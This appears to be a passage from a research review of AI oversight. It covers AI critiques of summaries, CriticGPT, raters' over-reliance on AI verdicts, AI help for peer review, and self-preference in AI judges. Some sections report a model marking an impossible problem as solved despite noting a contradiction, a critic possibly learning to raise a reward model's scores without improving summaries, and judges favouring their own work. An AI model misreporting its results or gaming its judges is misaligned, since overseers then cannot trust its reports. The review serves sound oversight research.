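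The results without a rater were less clear. Using critiques to choose summaries worked about as well when the model's own helpfulness score replaced the rater's verdict (C_m). This suggests that having a rater check the critiques helped only a little on summaries, unlike having a program check them on some other tasks. Scoring eight critiques instead of one (C_m8) brought no clear benefit, except perhaps for the largest models.

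All these comparisons rely on raters to decide which summary is better. Saunders and colleagues ran one test that doesn't. It used pairs of summaries they had collected for their experiment with assisted raters. The same person wrote both summaries in a pair, one honest and one with a deliberate flaw. The honest summary is the right choice, whether or not anyone notices the flaw in the other.

The researchers had their largest model write N critiques of each summary, and used the highest helpfulness score among those critiques to measure how flawed the summary was. They compared how often this measure identified the honest summary with how often the discriminator did so directly. The critique-based measure became more accurate as N increased, but it never matched the discriminator and seemed to be levelling off below it.

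The test also suggests that debate, which trains a model on whether its answers draw a helpful critique, would probably work less well on this task than training on people's direct judgements. Saunders and colleagues give several reasons why this might change. Larger models may do better, and a severity score would stop small complaints from counting as much as serious ones. Labels on this task may also be wrong mainly because raters are occasionally careless, and a discriminator with enough data can average out such errors. Critiques should help more where raters are systematically wrong.

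### Do the models know about flaws that they do not state?

In its announcement, OpenAI interpreted the CD gap as meaning that the models know about some problems they don't mention. The paper suggests only that they may, and it offers another explanation, that the discriminator recognises contractors by their style. The model wrote both summaries in the main measurement, so this explanation would require its summaries to imitate different contractors, which is possible for a model trained by imitation.

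The same person wrote both the honest and the misleading summary in each pair, so recognising the writer could not help the discriminator, but it still beat the critiques. Individual style is therefore unlikely to fully explain the gap. But people may write differently when they are trying to mislead, perhaps more vaguely, and the discriminator could have picked up on that. The critiques may also have done worse because the helpfulness score ranked small complaints too highly. In that case, the model may have named the deliberate flaw but given a different critique the top score.

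A CD gap can also arise when a model has no hidden knowledge of a particular flaw, because a summary can contain several errors and the model needs to notice only one of them to reject it. *LongNovel* (2026), which tested how well models detect errors in summaries of novels, found that some models were good at recognising that a summary contained errors but worse at catching particular types. Models caught wrong numbers and basic facts fairly well, but had trouble when a summary changed the order of events or their causes.

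Recognising something is also easier than recalling it. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that models are better at judging whether a given item is acceptable than at listing the acceptable items. Similarly, a critic may fail to think of a flaw that it would recognise if someone suggested it. This could be called unstated knowledge, but a checklist of possible flaws might be enough to bring it out. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), which tested AI judges on summaries of conversations, offers some support. Most of the judges detected invented content best when their instructions included the paper's detailed list of error types.

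A signal inside a model can predict errors without representing what is wrong, so it doesn't prove that the model "knows" about them. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) examined signals that earlier researchers had used to predict factual errors. It argues that these signals mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned about the subject. A false answer that comes from a strong learned association can look much the same inside the model as a true one. This evidence comes from a study of facts, not summaries.

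Training experiments give more direct evidence that a model can improve at judging answers without improving as much at criticising them. *Critique-RL* (2025) trained a critic with 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems, at first rewarding it only for judging correctly whether an answer was right. The accuracy of its judgements rose from 66.5% to 78.7%, but the accuracy of answers that another model revised using its critiques rose only from 44.2% to 45.9%. In one example, the critic detected the error but gave a poor suggestion, and the revised answer was also wrong. Rewarding the critic for successful revisions then raised the accuracy of revised answers to 48.6%. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) also found, on problems with expert-checked solutions, that being good at telling correct solutions from flawed ones did not always mean being good at grading specific errors.

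The reverse also happens, when a model's criticism is correct but its verdict is wrong. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) tested models on engineering problems that contained a contradiction. In one, a gauge reading was incompatible with the stated behaviour of a beam. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 wrote that the reading was inconsistent but still marked the problem as solved. More capable models therefore do not necessarily have a positive CD gap.

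### Limits of the 2022 measurement

Imitating contractors may have limited the critiques. The model learned to write what a contractor would typically write, which is not necessarily the most damaging criticism of a summary. Saunders and colleagues note that it was unlikely to produce a critique that none of the contractors would have written. The discriminator learned from contractors too, but it combines everything that might be wrong into one number, while a critique covers only one fault. Part of the CD gap could therefore reflect how people write critiques. The discriminator also had about twice as many training examples as the critic.

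Although the trend was flat, the measurements could easily have missed a slow narrowing of the CD gap, because they covered only five models and raters agreed with each other on only about 75% of comparisons. If raters err independently and equally often, that much disagreement makes every measured gap about 30% smaller than it really is.

The task was also easy, since raters needed at most about ten minutes per summary. Saunders and colleagues expect the CD gap to be harder to close on difficult, realistic tasks. They also acknowledge that some problems may be impossible for a model to put into words, and that training on critiques would not fix those.

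### What later studies of summaries measured

No 2025 or 2026 study of summaries appears to measure all three abilities on one scale. *Critique-RL* comes closest, in an additional experiment on news articles with a 7-billion-parameter model. The model wrote a summary, a critic commented on it and scored it from 1 to 10, and the model revised it. A reward model scored both versions. An untrained critic raised the average score from 19.69 to 19.94, and a trained critic raised it to 20.81. Training also reduced the average error in the critic's scores from 2.77 points to 0.98.

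These figures cover generation, critique and discrimination, but they do not give a CD gap, because an error on a ten-point scale cannot be compared with a gain in the reward model's raw score. The same reward model supplied both the training signal and the final scores, so the critic may have learned what raises that model's scores as well as how to improve summaries.

Research on question-focused summaries has mostly not examined judging or criticising. *ReSUM* (2026) measures how well models find and summarise the relevant parts of a meeting transcript. *Reasoning or Not?* (2025) used the same collection of meetings and found that models trained to reason at length wrote no better summaries than ordinary models did. *LongSumEval* (2026) observes that methods for refining summaries usually operate separately from the measures for evaluating summaries.

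Model-written summaries still contain flaws that a new measurement could use. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* found that summaries by five recent models were more fluent than human references but less informative and less faithful to the source. Those weaknesses correspond to coverage and accuracy, two of the kinds of flaw OpenAI's contractors looked for in 2022.

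## Do AI critiques make human raters better judges?

On summaries, choosing with the discriminator worked better than choosing with critiques, but a critique may still be more useful to a supervisor because a person can check it. Its usefulness then depends on whether people judge better after reading it. In experiments, people who see AI critiques report more flaws, including deliberately planted ones. There is much less evidence that their overall verdicts become more accurate, and people who see an AI's verdict tend to follow it even when it is wrong.

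### The 2022 assistance experiment

Saunders and colleagues gave raters a passage, a question about it and a summary, and asked them to write as many different critiques of the summary as they could. Half the raters worked alone. The others also saw up to eight critiques by the best model, sorted by the model's helpfulness score, which was shown next to each one. They could copy a critique into their own list and edit it.

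The summaries came from three sources: the model that wrote the critiques, a person doing the task honestly, and the same person trying to mislead. Raters judged each kind with and without help, for a total of six conditions. Each question had six raters, one per condition, and none had read the passage before. The researchers chose passages of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words, longer than those in the training data, so that help could make more of a difference. They set no time limit and told raters to take long enough to cover every possible critique at least 90% of the time.

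Assisted raters reported about 50% more flaws, with increases for all three kinds of summary. They found flaws in 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% for raters working alone, and gave those summaries an average mark of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6. They took slightly longer, mainly because they had more to write. The largest increases were in minor flaws and missing information, but assisted raters also reported more factual errors and more major and critical flaws.

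Raters edited 15.3% of the critiques they adopted from the model. They adopted about as many critiques as unassisted raters found by themselves. Since the total rose by only about half, assisted raters must have written roughly half as many critiques of their own as unassisted raters did. They may have adopted critiques that they would otherwise have written. But a rater with eight suggestions on the screen may also search the passage less carefully, and the counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

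### Planted flaws as a check on the critiques

Lower marks are an improvement only if the higher marks were too generous. If raters too readily accepted one of eight complaints about a sound summary, that would also produce more critiques, more summaries marked as flawed and lower marks. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that they could not distinguish valid critiques of poor answers from misleading critiques of good ones. They also describe some of the assisted raters' critiques as unimportant or nit-picky.

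The deliberately misleading summaries avoid part of this problem. The researchers asked for summaries that were clearly and severely wrong, but in a way that would take a reader a long time to notice. A writer could contradict a hard-to-find part of the passage or leave out an important detail that was easy to overlook. The writer also wrote a critique that would expose the flaw. In one case, the question was what happened to a girl called Yafa in the winter of 1990. In the misleading summary, soldiers took her mother. The model's critique correctly pointed out that they took her father.

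The writers later checked whether other raters had found the planted flaw and whether each of those raters' critiques was valid. The margins in the table are one standard error.

| Outcome on misleading summaries | Raters alone | Raters with AI critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% ± 5 | 45% ± 5 |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
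| Valid critiques of flaws the writer had not planned | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.06 |

The gain of 18 percentage points on planted flaws is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain on unplanned flaws is too small to distinguish from noise. Assisted raters wrote more critiques, and the share that were valid hardly changed, so both valid and invalid critiques increased. Invalid critiques rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

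The critiques seem to have helped about as much as a second human rater might have, at a much lower cost. If two raters each have a 27% chance of finding the planted flaw, and their chances are independent, at least one of them will find it 47% of the time. In practice the figure would be lower, because some flaws are hard for everyone to find. Even with the critiques, raters missed more than half of the planted flaws.

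Misleading summaries all contain a severe flaw, so they can't show how often critiques turn a rater against a good summary. Testing that would require summaries known to be sound. These are harder to produce than deliberately flawed ones, because nobody can guarantee that a summary has no flaws.

### Choosing between two answers

Raters who supply training data often compare answers instead of listing flaws. Saunders and colleagues first tried to measure how much AI critiques helped raters compare answers, scoring the raters' choices against the judgement of five-person panels. They saw no clear gain, found the task harder to work with, and switched to counting critiques.

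This is the more direct test of judgement, so the lack of a clear gain matters, but the result is weak evidence that critiques don't help. The summaries were easy to judge, which left little room for improvement, and detecting a small effect takes a lot of human time. Suppose critiques raised agreement with the panel from 75% to 78%. An experiment would need about 3,100 comparisons in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and five careful readers would have to set the standard for each pair.

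The 2022 experiment is therefore good evidence that critiques help people find errors they would otherwise miss, which is a promising start for supervision. It does not show that people given critiques choose the better answer more often, or that a model trained on their choices would improve.

### CriticGPT

OpenAI tested the idea again two years later, on computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic built on GPT-4. CriticGPT learned from raters' preferences between critiques, whereas Saunders and colleagues had trained their critic to imitate people's critiques. The experiment is still informative about how people work with a critic, though the model is now old.

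For most of CriticGPT's training data, contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. To make sure the bugs were hard to catch, they checked that an existing critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. On code with natural errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also caught many more of the planted bugs than human reviewers, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent around 50 minutes on each task.

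Contractors working with CriticGPT started from its comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often added new ones. These teams missed fewer serious problems than people working alone, but reported more trivial or invented ones. They were no more thorough than CriticGPT alone but invented fewer problems, so the people contributed mainly by filtering out bad comments.

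Invented bugs are hard to eliminate because a longer critique is more likely to include both the real problem and a false one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by favouring longer or shorter critiques, but they did not know which balance would produce the best training data. They also warn that critics may bias raters' labels in consistent ways, and they did not train a model on the assisted judgements to find out.

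The evidence closest to tasks where quality is a matter of judgement comes from ChatGPT training data that a first rater had marked "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code. The researchers ran CriticGPT on a large sample, and where it reported a problem, they asked people to review the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second rater reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% got a similarly poor rating.

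The comparison overstates how much CriticGPT helps reviewers judge answers. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so some of the difference comes from checking answers that were more likely to be flawed. The 24% also includes any cases in which a plausible but mistaken critique persuaded the reviewer, and there was no planted flaw or independent panel to identify those cases.

### Suggested labels on subjective tasks

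An AI's sway over people is clearer when the AI suggests the answer itself. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators. The main task used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid and vaccination, and a list of 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. Five people marked the themes that applied to each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

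Some annotators worked alone. Others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, shown as plain text, as text labelled as AI-generated, or as highlighted options in the form. Annotators working alone reached a majority for only 40% of the suggested themes, while those who saw the suggestions reached one for 81% to 87%, depending on the format. The share of suggested themes that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%.

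GPT-4 scored much higher when it was judged against these labels. Schroeder and colleagues used F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people working alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions, though its own labels were the same in both comparisons. The score of Llama, an open model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when annotators saw its suggestions.

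The shift could also change a study's conclusions. Without suggestions, "basing decisions on data" was the least common motive for getting vaccinated, appearing in 4 excerpts. With GPT-4's suggestions, it appeared in 19, tied with the second most common motive.

None of this shows that the assisted labels were worse. GPT-4 may have noticed themes that people overlooked, and the task has no answer key to check this against. The two models agreed with each other more closely (0.62) than either did with unassisted people, which could mean that the models shared an interpretation that people did not, or that the human labels were noisy. Annotators who saw suggestions generally reported more confidence and a better understanding of the community, but they were not faster and did no better on questions testing their understanding of the task.

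The experiment measures the AI's influence on human raters, so anyone measuring how well an AI judge agrees with people should collect the people's judgements before they see the AI's. Otherwise, some of the agreement will come from people following the AI.

### Evidence, verdicts and over-reliance

Researchers need a task where they know the right answer to find out when following an AI is a mistake. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) used fact-checking. Raters decided whether single sentences from answers by the company's Gemini model were accurate, and the researchers compared their decisions with labels from high-quality human raters. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence level.

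The AI alone was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences. Individual raters were right on 75.1%, and the majority vote of several raters on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the majority's verdict on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people on the 280 sentences where it was weakest. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, rated the sentences either without help or with different parts of the AI's output. Raters without help were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for those who saw search results and quotations but no reasoning or verdict. No other form of help brought a statistically significant improvement.

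The effect of AI assistance depended on whether the AI's verdict on a sentence was right. When it was right, seeing only the evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%, and seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict as well raised it to about 85%. When the verdict was wrong, people who saw the reasoning and verdict did significantly worse than people working alone, which wiped out most of the benefit. They over-relied on the AI, accepting its advice in cases where they would have done better without it. People who saw only the evidence did not over-rely on the AI. They were right on 64.0% of these sentences, against 61.5% for people working alone, a difference small enough to be chance.

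One group saw two full arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", as in a simple debate. This avoided over-reliance, but it didn't help raters when the AI's own verdict was right. Some raters may have ignored the arguments.

If a critique quotes the sentence in the passage that the summary contradicts, the rater has evidence to check, whereas a critique that only calls the summary inaccurate is close to a bare verdict. In the 2022 experiment, raters also saw the model's helpfulness score with every critique, which may have swayed them. No group saw the critiques without the score, so its effect is unknown.

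The four-point gain from evidence could be due to chance. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help, and the p-value for this one was 0.023. If none of the nine worked and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still look that good about one time in five. They repeated the evidence condition with more raters. Combining those raters' majority votes with the AI's verdicts gave 91.3% overall, compared with 89.3% earlier.

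Practice may explain part of that improvement. The 89.3% came from the first round, and many of the raters in the repeat had probably gained experience since then. In a final round, individual raters without assistance reached 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. Seeing evidence no longer helped them significantly, and seeing the full output with verdict and confidence made them worse. Combining unassisted raters with the AI now gave 90.3%, so more practice had closed about half of the two-point difference. Assistance that helps novices may be useless or harmful to experienced raters, the people companies would most want to rely on.

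People assisted by an AI can also do well without supervising it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*Confirmation Bias*, 2026) reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show a benefit from a simple form of assistance. They suggest that participants did well partly by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest.

Some invented numbers show why this looks like successful teamwork. Suppose a person knows the answer to 30% of the questions and the model is right 80% of the time, on questions the person knows and on the others alike. If the person defers on everything else, the team's accuracy is:

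0.30 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.86

The team beats the model by 6 points, but nobody has checked the model's work on the other 70% of the questions. If the model's accuracy rises to 98%, the same strategy adds only 0.6 points. Recchia and colleagues conclude that this strategy can't provide meaningful oversight as models become more capable. They recommend testing whether a method of assistance beats deferring to the model.

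Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments of their own and found no overall advantage for the simple methods they tested. In the main experiment, participants became more confident in the system's answers after doing research online, even when the answers were wrong, and this happened with and without the extra assistance. Looking for evidence therefore doesn't automatically protect people from wrong answers, since someone who already has an answer in mind may look for support and find it. The researchers claim these null results only for the methods and settings they tested.

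### Peer review

Scientific peer review is one of the largest tasks in which quality is a matter of judgement. Reviewers decide whether a paper is sound, original and important, and often nobody can verify their judgement at the time. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) examined ten common criteria and classified only one as having a relatively reliable standard when the decision is made. That criterion is whether the paper reports everything it should.

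Two machine-learning conferences have run randomized trials of AI help for reviewers, but neither trial was designed to show reviewers an AI critique of the paper. At ICLR 2025, the AI criticised the reviews. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly assigned papers to have none, half or all of their reviews considered for feedback. A system of five language models checked for vague comments, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system posted suggestions that only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see. Feedback went to 18,946 reviews, and reviewers could ignore it.

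One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama. The feedback pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. Such corrections were rare because the system had to quote the paper to support any claim of a misunderstanding, so most of its feedback was requests for reviewers to be more specific.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared two policies for reviewers at ICML 2026. One banned AI, and the other allowed reviewers to use it to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to ask for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. Among 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers moved a random 10% to the ban. They also randomly assigned a policy to some reviewers who were willing to work under either, which allowed a comparison between reviews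 of the same paper under the two policies.

The table separates outcomes that reflect someone's judgement of a review's quality from outcomes that only show a change in how reviewers or authors behaved. "AI help" means assignment to receive feedback at ICLR and assignment to the permissive policy at ICML. The ICLR rows on updates and preferences are an exception, because they cover only reviews that actually received feedback.

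| Trial | Outcome | Without AI help | With AI help | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | Reviews updated | 9.4% | 26.6% | Change |
| ICLR 2025 | Average words added to a review | 7 | 21 | Change |
| ICLR 2025 | Average words in authors' replies | 807 | 855 | Change |
| ICLR 2025 | Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% (not significant) | Change |
| ICLR 2025 | Readers' preference between the original and updated review | 11% for the original | 89% for the update | Perceived quality, in selected reviews |
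| ICML 2026 | Average characters in a review | 3,383 | 3,633 | Change |
| ICML 2026 | Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% (not significant) | Change |
| ICML 2026 | Area chairs' rating of a paper's reviews, in standard deviations | −0.05 | 0.03 | Perceived quality |

The 89% figure comes from only 100 pairs of reviews, which two AI researchers compared without knowing which version was which. Thakkar and colleagues had selected reviews where the reviewer received three or four suggestions and adopted more than 60% of them. The result shows that readers preferred reviews after reviewers had taken most of the advice. It doesn't give the average effect of offering feedback, because about three quarters of the reviewers who received it did not update their reviews. It also doesn't compare these updates with those the control group made without prompting.

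It is also unclear how much the reviewers' own judgement improved. In one published example, a reviewer complained that a paper applied its method only to image classification. The AI suggested two questions about extending the method to other tasks, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word. The comment became more useful, but the reviewer's assessment of the paper may have stayed the same. Average scores did not change significantly.

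Reviews can look better just because they are longer. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which evaluators rated reviews higher when researchers had padded them without adding useful information. In their own trial, area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, rated reviews written under the permissive policy 0.08 standard deviations higher. Adjusting for length halved the difference to 0.04. When Kim and colleagues compared reviewers under different policies on the same papers, the difference in quality disappeared, although the permissive reviews were still slightly longer.

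Compliance was poor, which makes these small effects harder to interpret. In an anonymous survey after reviewing ended, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using AI, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported at least one prohibited use. In a sample of reviews by people randomly assigned to a policy, an AI-text detector classified 48.2% as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy. The policies changed behaviour, but less than their wording suggests. The trial therefore estimates the effect of assigning reviewers to a policy, and AI help could have a larger effect on reviewers who actually use it.

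A stronger outcome measure would be whether reviewers catch known errors in a paper. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw, while GPT-4 could identify certain flaws. Because reviewers have so much room to improve, a trial that gave them AI critiques of papers with planted flaws could reveal much more than measuring review length or acceptance rates.

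Wang and colleagues showed people only one AI critique, of a single paper. They chose a rejected ICLR 2025 submission whose reviewers had disagreed, giving it 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10. ChatGPT-5.1 wrote a detailed critique without a score, and four new people with relevant backgrounds used it to rate the paper. Only two of them looked at the paper itself. Their ratings were 5, 5, 5 and 6. All four found this easier than ordinary reviewing, and three thought it improved the quality of their work.

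Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared critique may have anchored the ratings near the borderline by determining which strengths and weaknesses people considered. If so, closer agreement would not show better judgement, because all four could have overlooked whatever the critique left out. The narrower spread could also be chance, since each group had only four people and no new reviewers worked without the critique. The paper has no known correct score, so we cannot tell which set of ratings was more accurate.

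The critique was also compatible with very different verdicts. When Wang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rate the paper based on the same critique, it gave the paper an 8 and found no problems with what it had written.

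## Do models judge open-ended writing better than they produce it?

Unlike a summary, a short story has no source for raters to check it against. Motwani and colleagues measured the GD gap in fiction most directly, and found that small models could identify stories that were better than the ones they typically wrote. Comparisons on other tasks give mixed results. A model trained against its own judgement can also learn to score higher without writing any better.

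### Choosing among one's own stories

The experiment used two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which have 4 and 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, a model wrote N stories, compared every pair, and chose the story that won the most comparisons. This takes one comparison for two stories and 28 for eight. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then judged the chosen stories.

The chosen stories beat unselected drafts more than half the time, even when the model chose from only two. The win rate rose with every increase in N and was higher for the 8B model than for the 4B model at every N. Motwani and colleagues conclude that the gap exists in creative writing and grows with the number of drafts and model size.

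We would expect this growth with N from any judge that does better than chance, because the best of eight drafts is usually better than the best of two. The growth is still informative, because more drafts also make it more likely that one is bad in a way the judge misses. When Saunders and colleagues used critiques to choose summaries, going from four drafts to eight may have made the choice worse, but the stories show no such decline.

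Why the larger model has a larger gap is less clear. For two drafts, Motwani and colleagues prove that the gap is a product of two quantities:

gap = quality spread × judging skill

Quality spread is the average difference in quality between two drafts of the same story. Judging skill is the probability that the judge picks the better draft, minus one half, giving more weight to pairs that differ more. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, two drafts differ by 0.2 on average, and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time. The gap is the product of spread and skill, 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If the drafts differed by 0.4 on average, the same judge would produce a gap of 0.08. So the 8B model may be a better judge than the 4B model, or its stories may vary more in quality. The win rates don't show which explanation is right, and two models from one family are weak evidence for a trend.

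A bigger reservation is that the experiment treats GPT-5.2's verdicts as the truth. If Qwen and GPT-5.2 both rate ornate sentences highly, Qwen will appear to judge well when it picks the more ornate story, whether or not readers agree. The measured gap therefore partly reflects one AI's agreement with another, and the 8B model may just rate stories more as GPT-5.2 does. The study's human readers compared stories from a trained model with stories from an untrained one, but they did not compare chosen drafts with unchosen ones.

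### Judging and producing on other tasks

Three other papers compare judging with producing on tasks that have answer keys or agreed labels. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) tested whether models can recognise and produce language that suits its context. In *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?*, Bandyopadhyay (2026) had models answer questions about a passage and then judge their own answers. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* compared judging items one at a time with listing every item that meets a standard.

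| Study | What the model judged | What the model produced | Which ability was ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motwani and colleagues | Its own stories, in pairs | A story | Judging, in both models |
| Sieker and Zarrieß | Whether a response suits its context | A response, or one missing word | Judging in many models, producing in some of the strongest |
| Bandyopadhyay | Its own answer to a question about a passage | The answer | Producing, on three of four benchmarks |
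| *Judging Is Not Enumerating* | Whether a given item meets a standard | A list of all such items, or a set of tests | Judging, at every model size tested |

Story writing is the only one of these tasks where quality is entirely a matter of judgement, so all the evidence against a gap comes from tasks where someone can look up the answer.

Sieker and Zarrieß use the question of how old the current king of France is to illustrate why judging a reply can be easier than producing it. It is easy to see that "There is no king of France" is a good reply, but to produce it, a speaker has to notice the false assumption, decide not to answer the question as asked, and word a correction. On one set of German political questions with false assumptions, the small model Mistral-7B rejected the assumption in 2% of its own answers. When it had to label answers as accepting the assumption, rejecting it or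 unclear, it was right a little over 30% of the time. Guessing among the three labels would be right about a third of the time, so Mistral-7B did badly at both tasks despite the gap between the two figures.

The gap is more convincing on a second task, where both judging and producing had two options. The model had to choose between phrases such as "the sun" and "a sun", or judge whether a sentence containing one of them was appropriate. Qwen-3-14B was 56 percentage points more accurate as a judge. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, chose the right phrase every time and were 14 and 18 points less accurate as judges. On a third task, logical deduction, GPT-4.1 was 28 points better at completing a conclusion than at judging one, and GPT-5 was perfect at both.

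The second and third tasks are weak evidence that the gap disappears as models improve, because they ask for a single word, which requires almost none of the search that makes a story hard to write. Some of the scores also depend more on whether the model followed instructions than on how well it judged. On the logic task, only 5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts were in a format the researchers' program could read.

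Judging an item correctly was also a poor predictor of responding well to it. GPT-4o was an exception on one set of questions, where it responded well to 97% of the items it had judged correctly and 3% of the others. Llama-8B did worse on the items it had judged correctly, responding well to 6% of them and 22% of the rest. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) likewise found only a weak correlation between answering and judging across eleven models. A weak correlation doesn't show which ability is stronger, but it does mean that testing one is a poor substitute for testing the other.

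Bandyopadhyay's experiment rules out background knowledge alone, a common explanation for a gap between answering and judging, because the passage contained everything needed to answer. Two models still answered more accurately than they evaluated their own answers on three of four benchmarks. The exception was MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps of reasoning. The models seem to have judged carelessly. Their attention, a number inside the model that indicates how much it draws on each part of its input, was three to five times lower for the passage when judging than when answering, and very low for the answer being judged.

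Training one ability did not improve the other. Training models to answer made them accept answers too easily, and training them to evaluate made them worse at answering. This is evidence against the idea that a model's weights hold a single store of knowledge about quality that it can use for both tasks.

These results don't rule out a GD gap as Saunders and colleagues define it, because accuracy at judging and accuracy at answering are on different scales. A judge that approves every answer is as accurate as the generator. To beat the generator on accuracy, a judge has to reject more wrong answers than correct ones, which is difficult when errors are rare. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly. As a judge, it approves 85% of the correct answers and rejects 80% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are right 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 84.5% of the time, so it appears to be worse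 at judging than at answering. But suppose it writes two answers to each question and keeps the one it approves, choosing at random if it approves both or neither. If errors are independent, the kept answer is correct about 96% of the time, a GD gap of 6 points. Real errors cluster on hard questions, which would shrink the gain, but the gap can still be positive when a model judges less accurately than it answers.

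In the simplest test in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, models received a short list of words and a rule, such as containing a double letter. As models from the Qwen2.5 family grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters, their F1 score for judging single words rose from 0.60 to 0.77, while their score for listing all the words that fit rose from 0.26 to only 0.48. When the same models wrote the rule as a short program instead, the program scored about 0.99. The models could therefore express the rule, but they were bad at listing everything it covers in one go.

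Code has no such short rule to restate. Models that judged programs well wrote test suites that accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct programs, because the tests included requirements that were not in the specification. When GPT-5.1 reasoned before answering, its gap on the word lists fell from 0.259 to 0.008, but its test suites did not improve.

Fiction is closer to the code than to the word lists, since nobody has a short rule for what makes a story good. If the finding carries over, a model asked to write a checklist for judging stories may leave out qualities it would respond to when reading one, or invent requirements that good stories don't meet. Omissions would be harder to correct. Models reviewing a list noticed a wrongly included item six to seven times as often as a missing one, because only the wrong item is there to be challenged.

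### Self-preference

When a model compares its own work with someone else's, it may show self-preference, which means rating its own output higher than the quality justifies. This can happen even if the model does not recognise its own work. For example, a model biased towards long similes will both write them and rate them highly.

The bias would do most harm where people still do better work than models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six models, including two of the strongest available, on tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of employees. On tasks like these, a judge that favoured its own output could pass over better human work.

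A judge that picks its own work over a better human version may do so for several reasons. It may favour its own work in particular. It may favour any model's prose over human prose, as the AI judges in *Aligning Autoresearch* did. Or it may be unable to see what makes the human version better. Telling these apart requires other judges to look at the same pairs:

self-preference = how often a judge prefers its own work − how often other judges prefer that same work

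Suppose a model picks its own report over a human one in 75% of pairs, while experts pick the model's report in 40%, a difference of 35 points. If unrelated AI judges pick the model's report in 70% of pairs, then 30 of those points reflect a preference that AI judges share, and only 5 are particular to this model. Both comparisons are needed, because all 35 points would look like self-preference if the model were compared only with experts, and the shared 30 would be missed if it were compared only with other AI judges.

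That method needs experts whose judgments can be trusted. Selvam and Ghosh (2026) avoid this need by planting errors when they test systems that answer questions from supplied passages. They change one fact in a passage so that it leads to a different answer, and have models from the GPT, Grok and Gemini families answer from the altered text. The same models then judge every answer against the original passage, without being told which model wrote it. An answer that follows the altered passage contains a known error, so a judge that accepts it has made a mistake.

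With three writers and three judges, a test can also account for some writers producing more convincing errors and some judges being more lenient with everyone. Suppose Gemini passes 30% of its own flawed answers. If the other two judges also pass 30% of those answers, and Gemini passes 30% of the other writers' flawed answers, there is no sign of bias. If instead the other judges pass only 15% of Gemini's flawed answers, and Gemini passes only 15% of the other writers', Gemini is more lenient towards its own. The method works for factual contradictions and could extend to plot holes planted in a story, but not to dullness, because nobody can plant dullness and be certain that it is a flaw.

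Self-preference matters less for the experiment with self-chosen stories, because every candidate came from the same model. The judge could still favour the drafts most typical of its own style, which would make the measured gap too large if GPT-5.2 shared that preference and too small if it did not. The risk is greater in training, because a model that learns from its own judgements will write more and more of whatever it already rates highly.

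### Does the gap survive training?

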